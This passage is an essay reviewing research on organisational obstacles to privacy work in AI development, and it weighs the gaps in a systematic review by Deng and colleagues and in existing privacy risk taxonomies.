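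Organisational support has improved only in places. Companies have created specialist jobs and review procedures, and a few studies found that good documentation now counts towards some employees' performance targets. Counting documentation towards targets changes what the company rewards, which almost none of the privacy tools tested so far are designed to do. But practitioners still reported large differences in staffing between responsible AI and product development, and some worried that their work was turning into box-ticking.

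### Where privacy ranks

Four of the 161 studies asked practitioners to compare privacy with other principles, such as fairness and transparency. Deng and colleagues report that privacy came first in all four and attribute this to the strength of existing privacy law. Their explanation fits the interviews with product teams, where compliance was the most common motive for privacy work.

The pattern may be less consistent than this suggests. In *AI Ethics* (2022), a survey of practitioners and lawmakers, transparency ranked first, accountability second with the support of 71.7% of respondents, and privacy third with 69.7%. The survey may be an earlier version of one of the four studies. The gap between second and third place is small in any case, so neither result is much evidence of what people do at work.

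Practitioners can also rank privacy highly without having to act on it. In the earlier studies, those who raised privacy were usually thinking of software in general, so they could have had passwords and consent forms in mind rather than what a model can infer.

### What the review could have missed

Deng and colleagues stopped collecting papers in August 2025, a year before publication. Most of the studies they found concern older kinds of machine learning, such as systems that score loan applications, and only a few deal with generative AI. The review therefore offers little evidence about teams that build agents. It also omits the experiment with *Privy*, which appeared in September 2025.

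The samples are heavily Western, and only nine of the 161 papers included participants from Asia. The review gives the share of papers with American participants as about 80% in one place and 38% in another, so the exact geography is uncertain, but Asia is clearly underrepresented. The few studies of Asian practitioners suggest that this matters, since many of their participants were enthusiastic about technological progress and played down responsible AI.

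Privacy studies may be underrepresented too. The paper's example search terms include "fairness", "safety" and "red teaming" but not "privacy". The reviewers also excluded research on software in general, which contains most of what is known about privacy engineers.

Five of the nine authors work at Microsoft Research. Microsoft sells AI systems and created Fairlearn, one of the fairness tools that the review describes as increasingly popular, so the positive trends should be read with some caution. The Microsoft connection casts less doubt on the finding that companies neglect responsible AI work, because that finding reflects poorly on large AI companies. All nine authors had also published studies that qualified for the review, so they were partly assessing their own field.

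### Many descriptions, few tests

Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews, 28 used surveys and 26 used workshops. Three involved watching or questioning people while they worked, and two used controlled experiments. Some studies used more than one method.

Interviews can reveal obstacles but not what would happen if a company removed one. More interviews would probably produce the same explanations, because interviewees would have the same reasons to give them. An experiment could test whether deadlines are the obstacle by giving some teams two more weeks before launch.

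Deng and colleagues want researchers to spend less effort listing known problems and more testing remedies inside companies. They also want training, incentives, decision rights and escalation tested together, since each may depend on the others. A researcher could study the new performance targets for documentation by comparing teams before and after a company introduces them, without persuading the company to change anything.

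Research on privacy in ordinary software has the same weakness. Wijesundara and colleagues found their 32 papers among 7,428 search results. Many of the other results were irrelevant, but earlier reviews had also found that most privacy aids were proofs of concept that nobody had tried in practice.

### Where the missing detail is

Research on organisational causes is easier to find outside the literature on AI privacy risks. *A Narrative Review of Factors Affecting the Implementation of Privacy and Security* (Nurgalieva, Frik and Doherty, 2023) draws on two decades of work on software development to map what affects developers' privacy and security practices. *Designing for Privacy* (Egelman, Frik and Bernd, 2021), a project note on this line of work, describes a model whose levels run from the world outside the company, through the organisation, the product and the development process,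 to the individual developer. The model would cover causes such as a new privacy law, a promotion rule or an engineer's lack of training.

*Responsible AI Governance* (2024) reviews 61 articles to establish who is accountable for governing AI systems, what they govern, at which stage of development and how. In cybersecurity, *MORPHEUS* (2025) lists 50 human factors that make people more susceptible to attacks, including a group of social and organisational factors. This list is far more detailed than the four risks in the insider category, but it covers people who fall for attacks rather than those who decide how a company uses data.

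The claim that researchers neglect behaviour and organisation is therefore too broad. It is fair for technical conferences and several influential taxonomies, but studies of AI practitioners have described the organisational obstacles so often that another description would add little. Part of the disagreement comes from how reviewers search for papers. Billiris and colleagues looked for works that combined terms such as "data privacy" with "AI systems", and a study of promotion rules in a product team may contain neither phrase.

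The gap in the taxonomies has practical effects because other work builds on them. Privy relies on the twelve risks from Lee and colleagues, and Hadan and colleagues used the same twelve to decide which incidents counted as privacy incidents. The list describes harm to people well, but it doesn't prompt a team to check whether anyone has the authority to delay a launch.

Incident databases could add fields for who approved the use of the data, whether a privacy specialist objected and who could have stopped the release. Most of these fields would be empty at first, since companies seldom publish such details. Regulators could fill some of them, because they can demand internal documents that journalists never see.
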